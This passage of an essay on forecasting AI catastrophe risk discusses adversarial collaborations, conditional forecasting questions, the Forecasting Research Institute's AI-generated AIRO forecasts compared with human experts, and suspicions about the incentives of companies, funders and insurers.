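When worried and skeptical forecasters publish together, readers can't easily dismiss the result as one side's advocacy. The participants also have to agree on what they are forecasting, which avoids the usual confusion over what p(doom) means. The adversarial collaboration led by Rosenberg and colleagues barely changed either side's estimates, but readers could see that the disagreement was sincere.

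To make such disputes easier to settle, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions whose answers should shift people's estimates of AI risk. For example, an expert might put the risk at 20% and think there is a one-in-three chance that AI systems will start copying themselves by 2030. She could say in advance that she would raise her estimate to 40% if they did and lower it to 10% if they didn't. If 2030 passes without such copying and she still says 20%, listeners can ask her why. A campaigner who wanted to keep the number high would be reluctant to commit to lowering it.

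Forecasting tournaments tend to make participants less politically polarized, according to research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues that Harford (2026) mentions in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* People who only read the results don't get this benefit, which presumably comes from the open mind that good forecasting requires.

### Forecasts by AI systems

On September 11, 2026, three days after Jacob Coxon resigned, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook* (AIRO). Each week, four leading AI models search the web, estimate the chances of various disasters and give a short explanation with their main sources (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026). AIRO publishes the median of the four estimates. Its main question is about a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, around 800 million people.

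The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first results. The models put the chance of such a catastrophe caused by AI at 0.01% within a year and 0.47% by the end of 2030. Over longer periods, their estimates were higher than those of the human experts on LEAP, who had answered a similar question a few months earlier.

| Catastrophe that kills at least 10% of people | AI models | LEAP experts |
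|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| From any cause, by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

Because AIRO answers the same questions every week, nobody can accuse it of choosing a convenient time to publish, as critics accused insiders who gave warnings just before Anthropic sold shares. Its figures can also change from week to week. In October, Harford gave the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 as less than 5%, compared with 6% in the launch post.

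AI systems have become good forecasters. On ForecastBench, the institute's accuracy test, answering "50%" to everything earns 50 points and perfect foresight earns 100. Harford reports scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialized AI systems and 62.8 for ordinary people, though the superforecasters answered different questions, in 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a direct contest in which a team of ten professional human forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be luck. The humans had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

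These tests mostly cover events that people can check within months, so they are weak evidence that AI can forecast a catastrophe in 2050. AI systems don't get tired, so they could in principle answer the hundred thousand questions needed to show whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. But most of those questions would have to be about everyday events, and skill at those might not carry over to forecasting extinction. AI systems may also be worse at conditional forecasts, which matter most for policy. According to Alexander, AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

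### Whom listeners suspect instead

The companies that train AI models have a financial interest in AI, even though the models themselves do not. AIRO's first forecast used two models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and critics had just accused staff at both companies of fear marketing. Harford finds the prospect of accurate forecasts from systems that such powerful companies control "not wholly reassuring", since people often make predictions to shape the future.

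In the first results, the lowest estimate for 2050 was 1.5%, from Anthropic's Opus 5, and the highest was 7.5%, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These estimates don't look like marketing that plays up danger, though a critic could still suspect Anthropic of training its model to sound calm. Comparing models from companies and countries with competing interests would help test that suspicion. But agreement between them would be weak evidence, because the models learn from much of the same human writing and can look up human forecasts before giving their own.

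Institutions, like companies, have funders. Open Philanthropy, which has close ties to effective altruism, funded the adversarial collaboration. Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters as a group tend to be worried because their community overlaps with that movement. Yet LEAP's median of 2% by 2050 is far below the figures many worried researchers give, and Murphy and colleagues stress that most LEAP forecasts fall well short of AI company leaders' warnings about superintelligence. An institute that wanted to spread alarm would have little reason to publish either finding.

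*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes that the US government make insurers estimate the cost of the most severe AI risks, as it already does for hypothetical terrorist attacks. Insurers have a financial reason to be accurate, because they lose money if they charge too little and lose customers to competitors if they charge too much. But insurers as a group might welcome a scare that sells policies, and like traders in a prediction market, they have no reason to price in human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect a payout.

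All of these arrangements move the suspicion to someone else. They can still be an improvement, because outsiders can check an institution's questions and methods more easily than a researcher's motives. Critics noticed a mistake in how the first LEAP report presented a question that asked panelists to predict other people's judgments. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, and titotal, the critic who had found errors in the *AI 2027* model, published a full explanation of the mistake. The institute's launch post for AIRO also misreports Dario Amodei's vaguer 25% estimate as a chance of human extinction.
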